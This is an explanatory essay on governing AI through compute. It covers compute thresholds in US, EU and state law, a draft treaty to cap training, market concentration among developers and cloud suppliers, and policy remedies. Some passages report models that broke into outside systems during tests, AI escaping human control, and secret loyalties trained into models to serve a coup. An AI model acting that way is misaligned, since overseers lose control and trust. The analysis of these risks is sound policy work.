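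Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, a physical material that governments can track more easily than the knowledge of how to use it. They base their case on four properties of compute: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

A cluster of 20,000 H100s, like one that Amazon's cloud business had announced, is detectable because it draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, about as much as 20,000 American homes. The world had only around 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts in 2023, by one estimate, few enough for an official to keep a list. A developer might hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. But finding a building does not reveal what its chips are computing, so officials need reports from the owner to learn that.

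Compute is excludable because the owner of a chip can disconnect it from the network, and a cloud company can close a customer's account. Governments have much less control over ideas. In the 1970s, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. Using a chip also leaves less computing time for others, whereas any number of people can use the same algorithm at once.

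Compute is quantifiable because officials can calculate the most that a cluster could do. At 40% utilisation, the 20,000 H100s would perform

20,000 chips × 396 teraFLOP/s × 100 days ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Even at peak speed, the chips would reach only 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, about a third of what Grok 4 took. An inspector who knows only the number and type of chips can therefore rule out a training run of Grok 4's size in that time. Nobody can count talent in the same way. Sastry and colleagues mention citation counts as a measure of scientists' productivity, but these favour older researchers and vary between fields.

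The concentrated supply chain lets a government act through a handful of companies. The United States has used this to restrict exports of advanced chips and of the machines that make them. A buyer who cannot get a machine from ASML, for example, cannot get the same technology elsewhere. Such controls also give the excluded country a reason to build its own industry, so they may gradually make the supply chain less concentrated.

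Sastry and colleagues describe three ways governments could use these properties. Governments could gain visibility, for example by requiring cloud companies to check who their largest customers are and report what they rent, or by keeping an international register of chips. They could change the allocation of compute by giving chips to academics or to projects that defend against attacks. They could also enforce rules, either by having manufacturers limit how fast chips exchange data with chips outside a small group, which would make a large training run impractical, or by requiring several parties to approve a run before it starts. Some of these ideas still need basic research, and the co-authors disagree about which are desirable. They warn that monitoring could expose private data and commercial secrets, and recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

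### What the laws switch on

Most existing rules aim at visibility and use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer has legal duties. The first prominent one was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to notify the government, report how they protected the model's parameters and share the results of safety tests. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and required owners of large clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three states have since adopted the 10²⁶ figure.

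The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and is more flexible. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer may also argue that the model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its number of users, and can change the threshold.

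California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 each set one threshold for training compute and another for company revenue. The law firm Latham & Watkins considers their definitions materially identical. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a report on each new frontier model. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In New York, companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*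 (2026).

| Rule | Training compute | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for biological models) | Notify the government, report on security, share test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Report on each model; published framework above $500 million of revenue | In force since January 2026 |
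| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | Similar, with a yearly independent audit | Takes effect in January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |

New York first used the cost of computing to decide which companies to cover. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original act applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Legislators replaced these thresholds with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is less than 1% of the estimated rental cost of training Grok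 4, so the act will probably influence developers more through publicity than through fines.

ARI, an American advocacy group that wants a stricter federal law, objects that none of these laws requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. The federal government has also intervened without publishing a threshold. ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Officials can probably do this because they deal with only a few companies, which supports conclusion B, but developers cannot know the rule in advance.

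### Which models the lines catch

Under the assumptions used to price GPT-3's run (H100s at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour), a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 10²⁶ about $140 million. Heim and Koessler, using more optimistic assumptions, put these at $7 million and $70 million. Hobbyists and nearly all universities can't afford runs of either size, so neither threshold affects them. The estimates below show how the thresholds apply to better-known developers.

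| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU line (10²⁵) | State line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | Below | Below |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |

Kimi K2.5 falls below both thresholds, although it slightly outscored Grok 4, which is above both. Grok 4's training used compute unusually inefficiently, so this comparison exaggerates the problem. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 flagship, is a less extreme case. A speculative estimate puts its training compute below the state threshold. If the estimate is right, the duty to report on each new frontier model would not have covered GPT-5. OpenAI would still have counted as a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5, whose estimated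 chip-hours imply well over 10²⁶ FLOP.

### The compute that thresholds leave out

A compute threshold measures the training of one model, but Denain and Wu found that final training runs took less than a quarter of R&D compute spending at all three companies they studied. The laws differ in how much of the remainder they count, though none counts ordinary experiments. Davis Polk notes that New York and California add later training and fine-tuning to the original run. A recital of the AI Act, which guides its interpretation, also includes the computing used to generate synthetic data.

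Leaving out experiments is reasonable if the aim is to estimate what a particular model can do, because a failed experiment adds nothing to that model's abilities. Heim and Koessler recommend counting even less, only pre-training compute, because scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute and developers often fine-tune the same model many times. Their other reason, in 2024, was that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute used. That last reason has weakened since developers began to use far more reinforcement learning.

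The omission matters more if the aim is to supervise a company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a developer that protects a powerful new algorithm so poorly that a foreign government steals it. The algorithm could have come from years of experiments without any released model crossing a threshold. Another developer might use a model only internally, to trade on financial markets. The danger would then depend on the developer's other systems and staff as well as on the model.

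The count itself is less certain than the single number in a statute suggests. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asks how officials should treat models that use only some of their parameters for each token. She recommends counting all of them. DeepSeek-V3 shows what is at stake:

- With the 37 billion parameters it uses for each token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.
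- With all 671 billion, the same formula gives about 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold.

The lower figure is the better estimate of the arithmetic the chips performed. Hooker prefers the higher one because performance depends on all the parameters. Officials could settle this by choosing a method, but Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder questions, such as whether to count a run twice if it fails and restarts, and what to do if a model keeps learning after its release. States might answer these differently, and companies would have an incentive to stay just below the threshold.

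Specialised thresholds add another loophole. The American order's lower threshold applied to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so a developer could have avoided it by keeping such data below half of the total. The threshold may also have been too low, since at least one biological model exceeded it sixfold without, in Hooker's view, clearly posing a new kind of risk.

### Capability gained without more training

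Training compute also doesn't measure improvements that come when a model is in use. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which performs better when it has more time to think, along with a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Hooker cites an estimate that techniques applied after training can improve a model by as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would perform like one trained with 10²⁶. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together, and no threshold applies to their combined compute.

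Heim and Koessler knew of the same estimate and still thought thresholds useful. They suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower to leave room for later improvements. They also expect those improvements to help large models at least as much as small ones, so the largest models should remain the most capable. This is a good argument for using thresholds to find the leading models. It does not help much with capabilities that are dangerous at a fixed level, because a smaller model may reach that level soon after the largest one does.

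Distillation creates the same difficulty, because the copy needs much less training than the original. New York's legislators initially tried to deal with this in the RAISE Act. According to A&O Shearman, the original version covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute used to train them cost more than $5 million. On the assumptions used here, that is about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 4% of the general threshold. The amended definition follows California's, and JD Supra notes that California's act does not explicitly cover distilled models.

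People who obtain a model's parameters can also fine-tune it, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model the size of Kimi K2.5, 1% would cost about $80,000 and use far too little electricity for anybody to notice from the bill.

### A fixed line in a changing field

Even if training compute measured capability perfectly, a fixed threshold would become cheaper to cross each year as chips improve, so more developers could afford to cross it. If the amount of computing a dollar buys keeps rising 49% a year, the price of 10²⁶ FLOP will fall from $140 million to about $19 million in five years and to under $3 million in ten.

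*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that more than 200 will exceed 10²⁶ by 2030, compared with a handful in 2026. An office that can examine ten models a year may not be able to examine 200. The $500 million revenue test reduces this workload somewhat in the three states, since a small company that crosses the compute threshold has only the lighter duties.

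Adding a minimum cost would not solve the problem. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A minimum cost exempts poorer developers, but a fixed sum buys more computing every year. After five years of the same improvement in chips, a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost less than $100 million, so such a law would no longer cover it.

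Better methods, however, are a reason to lower the threshold. If the compute needed for a given result falls sixfold a year, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP will take 10²⁵ after about 15 months. At threefold a year, it will take just over two years. To keep covering the same capability, officials would have to lower the threshold about as fast as methods improve, which would bring in many more developers. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this tension and do not think it obvious which way the threshold should move.

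Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts itself to catch a fixed percentage of each year's models, and an index that combines several measures of risk. A percentage would keep regulators' workload manageable, but it would release a model from scrutiny when better ones appeared, even if the older model could still help someone build a weapon. *The Limits of Thresholds*, from the AI company Cohere, where Hooker led a research group, also recommends thresholds that change over time. Cohere develops AI models, so it has an interest in how such rules work.

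### A first filter, or a rule for large companies

Heim and Koessler answer most of these objections by using thresholds only as an "initial filter". The filter picks out models that deserve a closer look, and evaluations of what each model can do then determine which precautions the developer must take. Training compute suits this filter because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model. A benchmark score is available only after training, and the developer may be able to adjust it. Other regulators use similar thresholds. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, whether or not a particular platform has caused harm.

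This addresses the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because the second step can clear them. But a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches that step, so the Commission's power to add models from below it is an important part of the European design. The Commission must first learn about those models some other way.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They argue that companies change more slowly than models, and that a regulator that supervises the whole company can examine its security, staff and internal use of AI. American law already regulates many banks and insurers this way, because a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product risky.

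They also see a danger in basing duties on what a model can do. A company that must take expensive precautions once it discovers a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for one. The AI Act reduces this problem by requiring evaluation above its threshold, but a developer below the threshold can still choose not to test for dangerous abilities.

The company test would currently cover developers of about the same size as the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold does. If a tenth of a $1 billion budget went on final training runs, that tenth would buy roughly 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Unlike the threshold, the company test would still work if OpenAI or Anthropic began to build its best products from small models.

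The rule would do less about companies that trail the leading developers. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent far less than $1 billion on R&D compute in the periods their prospectuses cover, yet Z.ai went on to release GLM-5.3, the model behind the Firefox attacks. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their rule would leave out smaller companies, and see this as an advantage because regulators have limited time and expertise. Excluding smaller companies is sensible if the aim is to learn about new risks where they first appear, but it is a poor way to contain those risks afterwards.

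Under the revenue test in the state laws, a start-up with $5 billion from investors and no customers could also train a frontier model without counting as a "large" developer. A test based on spending would cover such a company.

### Capping compute or preparing for its spread

The same facts about cost and efficiency have led to opposite policies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty on behalf of MIRI. They believe that an AI far more capable than people would probably escape human control, and want to prevent anyone from building one until researchers know how to make it safe. A coalition led by the United States and China would

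- ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP
- approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP
- leave smaller runs alone.

The ban would let existing models stay in use, but of the six in the table above, only GPT-3 could be trained again. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because they consider setting the limit too high much worse than setting it too low.

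To make the ban enforceable, the treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in monitored facilities. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone secretly using one group of that size could therefore break the rule on approval fairly easily but would struggle to break the ban.

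Better training methods would shrink this margin. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, then after two years the same 16 chips could take about seven weeks to train a model as capable as one that now requires 10²⁴ FLOP, although the gains may be smaller in runs of this size. The treaty therefore also restricts research on more efficient algorithms, and uses interviews and whistleblowers to help detect violations.

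This is the hardest part to enforce because it means controlling ideas, which have none of the properties that make compute governable. Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations Barnett studied, and the treaty would let anyone own 16 without monitoring. Inspectors could watch leading companies and well-known researchers, but a small group working privately would be hard to find. Scher and colleagues concede that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective and that the political will for it does not exist.

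Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue for almost the reverse in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect attempts to restrict access to fail because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of using it keeps falling. They prefer resilience, preparing society to withstand misuse and accidents. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, but an email provider can filter suspicious messages whichever model produced them.

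The treaty depends on the first premise, that more capable AI needs more compute, and on the weaker version of the fourth, that frontier training needs large clusters under someone's direction. Its restrictions on research are meant to make the third premise true by stopping the price of a dangerous capability from falling. The case for resilience depends on the third premise being false. If prices stayed high and nobody published or stole a model's parameters, governments could restrict access for a long time, and preparing everyone else would be less urgent.

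The short lag of open-weight models supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation under present conditions. It is weaker evidence about what would happen under a treaty, because today's followers copy and distil from leaders who keep advancing. If the leaders stopped, followers would lose their best source of ideas and training data. They could still improve their methods with small experiments, so progress might slow greatly without stopping.

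Resilience, too, works only if defenders get the chance to recover and learn. That is realistic for most fraud and many cyberattacks. But resilience would not help against a single failure that ended human control, the event Scher and colleagues want to prevent. The price of compute cannot settle the disagreement over how likely such a sudden loss of control is. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it unlikely, partly because they expect people to take decades to adopt AI in important work.

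## How expensive compute concentrates power

High costs leave governments only a few large developers to watch, but they also give those developers power over everyone else. A few companies may dominate the market, or developers may depend on suppliers that also compete with them. Outside researchers may lose the means to check the companies' work, and most countries may have no large AI computers of their own. Each of these problems needs its own evidence. Anthropic, for example, is not a monopolist because it has strong competitors, but it rents much of its computing from them.

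### Fixed costs and the risk that one company pulls ahead

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, explain why the market for large models favours big companies. A developer pays to create a model once, however many people use it, so that cost per customer falls as sales grow. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent an estimated $5.93 billion or more on computing for training, research and its own use, or about 36 cents per dollar of revenue. A competitor with a fifth of the sales would have to spend about $1.82 per dollar of revenue to match that spending, and would lose money on computing alone.

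The same model can also write software, summarise contracts and answer customers' questions, so a company that has paid for it can enter new markets cheaply. Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could tip, meaning that a lead reinforces itself until competitors give up. This could happen, for example, if a developer uses its best model to build the next one faster than others can. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the company's prospectus, describes this as Anthropic's core business plan and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

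The need for capital also keeps newcomers out. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic's November share sale was the largest stock-market debut ever, passing the record SpaceX set in June. Both companies build frontier models, SpaceX through SpaceXAI, which it owns.

So far, however, no single company has come to dominate the market. Weber and Renbarger (2025) write in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* that a year earlier, observers could have described the contest as between Google and OpenAI, with Anthropic among the smaller players. At the start of 2025, Anthropic was earning about $1 billion a year and OpenAI about $5.5 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion. The two may count sales through partners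 differently, but Anthropic evidently caught up within two years after starting with less than a fifth of OpenAI's revenue.

Customers also seem willing to switch. thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models were less useful than competitors'. The falling price of a given capability puts further pressure on any company that stops improving.

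This competition is still among very few companies. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although their best models are only months behind. Sales are much more concentrated than technical ability. This fits Korinek and Vipra's account of fierce competition today with a tendency towards concentration later. It does not show whether, or when, that later concentration will happen.

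### Investors that are also suppliers and competitors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic, sell its models to their own customers and develop competing models. Amazon and Google are also among Anthropic's largest investors. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, sales through the three companies' cloud services made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026.

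The cloud companies keep a fee on these sales. Anthropic's fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If the three companies received the whole increase, they kept about 35 cents of every dollar customers paid for Claude through them.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, studied such arrangements in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Its staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained shares in the developers' profits or revenue and some rights to be consulted. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, give the cloud companies sensitive information and deprive other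 developers of computing power and engineers. The report did not find that any of the deals was illegal.

Anthropic's prospectus, published the following year, gives good support to one of those concerns, the worry about changing supplier. Anthropic must spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it, and must pay the difference if it spends too little. Moving to another cloud company would therefore mean paying twice for some of the same computing.

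Anthropic also confirms that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and warns that they could favour their own models. Some of their funding comes with conditions. Amazon will release up to $15 billion in steps as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A developer with such targets has a reason to keep expanding even when it would prefer to wait.

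There is much less evidence that these investors control Anthropic directly. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* puts Amazon's stake after the share sale at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%, but neither company's shares carry votes. Amazon has no seat on the board and cannot send an observer. It also chose to keep a limit on its ownership. Without that limit, its loans to Anthropic could convert into shares and raise its stake to 23.8%.

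Anthropic also has some protection against pressure from any one supplier. It uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and at the end of September it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than enough to cover the $69.8 billion in payments due within the next 12 months without new money. Its suppliers also need it to succeed. Amazon, for example, has built a large campus around Anthropic's models. Still, a chip shortage would hurt Anthropic sooner than losing Anthropic as a customer would hurt Amazon.

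These ties now extend to chip companies. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which design chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them, bought Anthropic shares in a private sale in November. Broadcom also guarantees debt that other companies raise to buy chips for Anthropic. Hindustan Times describes one such deal of $35 billion, in which a company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and rents them out. If Anthropic could not pay its rent, Broadcom would bear part of the loss. A new developer would have to compete for the same chips against a company that the chip makers partly own.

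### Research that outsiders cannot repeat

*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) measured how far AI research has moved out of universities. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021, when their models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. About 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that industry also produced nearly 90% of notable models, a broader group, in 2024.

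Universities still contribute ideas, because many useful innovations need only a few chips to develop, but they have mostly lost the ability to test them at the largest scale. Ahmed and colleagues also worry about which questions get studied, since a company has less reason to study uses that make no money or risks that would embarrass it.

Outsiders who can't train a comparable model have to rely on what the developer discloses, and developers are disclosing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, another Stanford-led project, scores companies out of 100 on how much they publish about their data, their computing and the effects of their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers changed some of the questions and companies between editions, so the size of the fall is less certain than the low 2025 score.

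An academic with a paid account can still ask a closed model thousands of questions and measure its answers. This can reveal bias or dangerous knowledge, but not what text the model learned from, whether that text included the test questions, or how the company uses a more capable, unreleased version. Researchers can examine the internals of open-weight models, but those models are usually some months behind the ones that raise new risks.

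### Countries with and without large AI computers

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, found that only a little over 30 countries host the specialised chips that major cloud companies rent out. Most of Africa and South America had none. The study leaves out private clusters and government supercomputers, but few countries without public clouds are likely to have many of these.

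Hawkins and colleagues ask three separate questions about a country's position in AI computing: whether the computers are on its territory, whether a domestic company runs them, and who designed the chips. A European country might host a large data centre that an American company runs on Nvidia chips. The country can tax and inspect the site, but the American government could restrict the supply of new chips, and the operator could move its most valuable work elsewhere. Only the United States and China have large domestic companies at each of these levels, and China's chip makers are still behind.

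A country without large AI computers can still use models over the internet or run small open-weight ones. But in a dispute, a foreign government might order a company to cut off service, as it might with payments or satellite images. Whether this weakness matters as much as a lack of oil or weapons depends on how many essential services come to rely on frontier models.

### Whether a few people could seize power

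Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe the most serious political danger. Rulers and plotters have always needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials who refuse orders can stop them. If AI systems replaced those people, a head of state, a general or the leaders of an AI company might take power illegally with very few human allies. The argument needs four premises:

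1. AI systems can do the work of the people whose cooperation a ruler now needs.
2. A small group has much better systems than anyone else, or far more of them.
3. The systems obey that group, openly or through loyalties that its members have hidden in training.
4. Nobody else stops the group in time.

The main objection to the idea that AI could replace people is that governing requires physical force. Software can't guard a parliament, and an army would need large numbers of autonomous weapons before its soldiers' refusal to follow orders stopped mattering. Armies might adopt these weapons slowly or keep people in command of them. Davidson and colleagues reply that a group may not need to replace everyone. AI help with hacking, weapons design, propaganda and strategy could let a small force defeat a larger one, and competition between countries may push armies to automate faster than is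 wise.

A large technical advantage also looks unlikely at present, since open-weight models are only months behind closed ones and several companies are close together at the front. But a lead could grow quickly if AI systems began to do most AI research and the leader kept its best system to itself. Even with equally good models, whoever could run more copies would have more power. If one copy needs 50 chips, a company with OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents could run about 35,000 copies at once, while somebody with 500 chips could run ten. Publishing a model's parameters doesn't close this gap, so the cost of compute matters even when everyone has the same software.

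The models' obedience is also doubtful, because developers do not yet control them well. Companies whose models broke into outside systems during tests could hardly rely on those models to serve as a secret army. A loyalty secretly trained into a model might fail to work, or one of the many employees who handle training might discover it. But this objection weakens as developers get better at controlling their models. A model that reliably follows its owner's instructions is less likely to cause accidents, but it is also more useful to an owner who wants to break the law. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, whoever asks.

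Courts, competing companies, employees and other countries could all resist. A 2026 dispute gives this objection some support. Hindustan Times reports that the Trump administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company set limits on military use of its technology. Anthropic sued, and one judge ruled for the company while another sided with the government in a narrower case. The case is less reassuring if the government itself is the danger, since officials could punish a company for refusing or turn to one that agrees. The courts also took months, which may be too slow against systems that can act in hours.

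None of the four premises is absurd, but all of them have to hold, and nobody can reliably calculate how likely that is. Precautions are justified even if the probability isn't high, because a successful seizure of power could be very hard to reverse. Many precautions, such as dividing control of the most capable systems among several people, also cost little compared with training those systems.

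### The claim that concentrated control is safer

Concentration may also reduce some risks. With fewer developers, each has less reason to cut safety tests to stay ahead, thieves have fewer places to steal a dangerous model from, and governments have fewer companies to supervise. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, a Reuters analysis of a draft prospectus, summarises Anthropic's position as the belief that reducing AI's risks requires concentrating control and capital in ever fewer hands.

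That summary is in Reuters' words, and Anthropic's claim in the quoted phrases is narrower. Anthropic calls its seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This is a reason to let them control Anthropic, but does not imply that the industry should have fewer companies. In the same document, Anthropic warns that AI could "concentrate power and wealth" in ways that harm society.

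Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that Anthropic's founders control a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, however many ordinary shares the company issues. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Together, these ordinary shares make up roughly 9% of the company, counting all the shares it may have to issue. The seven founders can therefore outvote everyone else on most matters despite their small economic interest.

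The founders do not hold all the power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the share that gives it this right carries no financial stake for its members. If most of the founders can't agree, the votes of their special share are split in the same proportions as the public vote. That share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the arrangement for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. However, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

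Founders who cannot lose a vote are free to delay a profitable model, and Anthropic did delay one in November. But the structure does not protect anyone from the founders' mistakes. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a critical commentary, objects that ordinary shareholders must trust the founders to always do the right thing. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in claiming that its leaders deserve unusual control, and it made that claim while asking investors for money. Its argument would be stronger if outsiders could remove leaders who broke their promises.

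### How the remedies compare with frontier budgets

Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $108 million a day. The table below compares that with the budgets of several public bodies and plans, using approximate exchange rates.

| Institution or plan | Budget | Time Anthropic takes to spend as much on computing |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, one year | about $425 million | 4 days |
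| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), six years as proposed | $2.6 billion | 24 days |
| EU fund for AI gigafactories | €20 billion | about 7 months |
| CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, one year | about $1.5 billion | 2 weeks |
| Britain's AI Security Institute, initial funding | £100 million | just over 1 day |

*Competition law* does not need a large budget, since a regulator can forbid a contract without matching the company's spending. A regulator could stop a cloud company from favouring its own models or buying a developer outright. But enforcement is slow. Weber and Renbarger report that in September 2025 a judge let Google keep its Chrome browser but ordered it to share search data with smaller competitors. The government had brought that case almost five years earlier, months after GPT-3 appeared. Britain's competition authority looked at Amazon's and Google's partnerships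 with Anthropic in 2024 and decided that neither qualified for a full merger investigation.

Competition law can't remove the fixed cost of research, so breaking up a developer might leave two companies that each have to pay it. Competition law could also get in the way of safety, because competing companies that agreed to delay their next models might violate rules against cartels unless a government had approved the agreement.

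*Public compute* gives researchers access to chips they could not buy. An American task force proposed the full National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in 2023, and the National Science Foundation began a pilot the following year with help from companies including Nvidia and Microsoft. The proposed budget averages $433 million a year. Spent entirely on renting H100s at $2 an hour, that would buy about 217 million chip-hours a year, less than the 246 million used for Grok 4's final run. Because the NAIRR would divide its resources among many projects, it could help academics test other people's models and study smaller ones, but not compete at the frontier.

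The European plan is much larger. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a fund for four or five gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. One such site could repeat Grok 4's final run in roughly 100 days if a single project had it to itself. That would put a European public project within reach of the 2025 frontier, although the largest companies now each use more than ten times as many chips. The gigafactories would share their capacity among start-ups, industry and researchers, and would probably have to buy most of their chips from Nvidia.

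Open weights reach far more people for less public money, because someone else has already paid for the training. A hospital or a small country can use them to run a capable model without asking an American company for permission. But the supply depends on developers that earn much less than the leaders and may stop publishing. Open weights also spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones, and the owners of large clusters can still run far more copies than anyone else.

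*An international project* would try to put the most capable systems under shared control. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure institution with the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI, while member countries stop such work elsewhere. People often compare such plans with CERN, whose yearly budget would pay for about two weeks of Anthropic's computing. Governments could afford more, but they would have to agree on who votes, who gets access and who oversees the inspectors. An international monopoly would take power from private companies and individual governments, but it would concentrate that power in one institution that somebody might take over.

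Outside auditors are the cheapest option, because they need access to a developer's systems and records but don't have to train a rival model. Davidson and colleagues recommend checks for hidden loyalties, which auditors cannot do properly without that access. According to thezvi, Anthropic has agreed to let independent evaluators work inside the company, but says that any slowdown in development would have to apply to the whole industry. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and one who cannot publish findings or stop a release has little power. An audit's effect therefore depends much more on its legal terms than on its budget.

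### Why sharing compute and supervising it conflict

Most of these remedies try to give more people access to capable AI, but supervision is easiest when few people have it. Suppose a million AI chips belong to ten owners with 100,000 each. Any of the ten could train a model on the scale of Grok 4, so no single company would have a monopoly, and a small team of inspectors could visit every site. If 10,000 owners had 100 chips each, none could train such a model alone, but all of them could run or adapt an open-weight model, and inspectors would have 10,000 places to watch.

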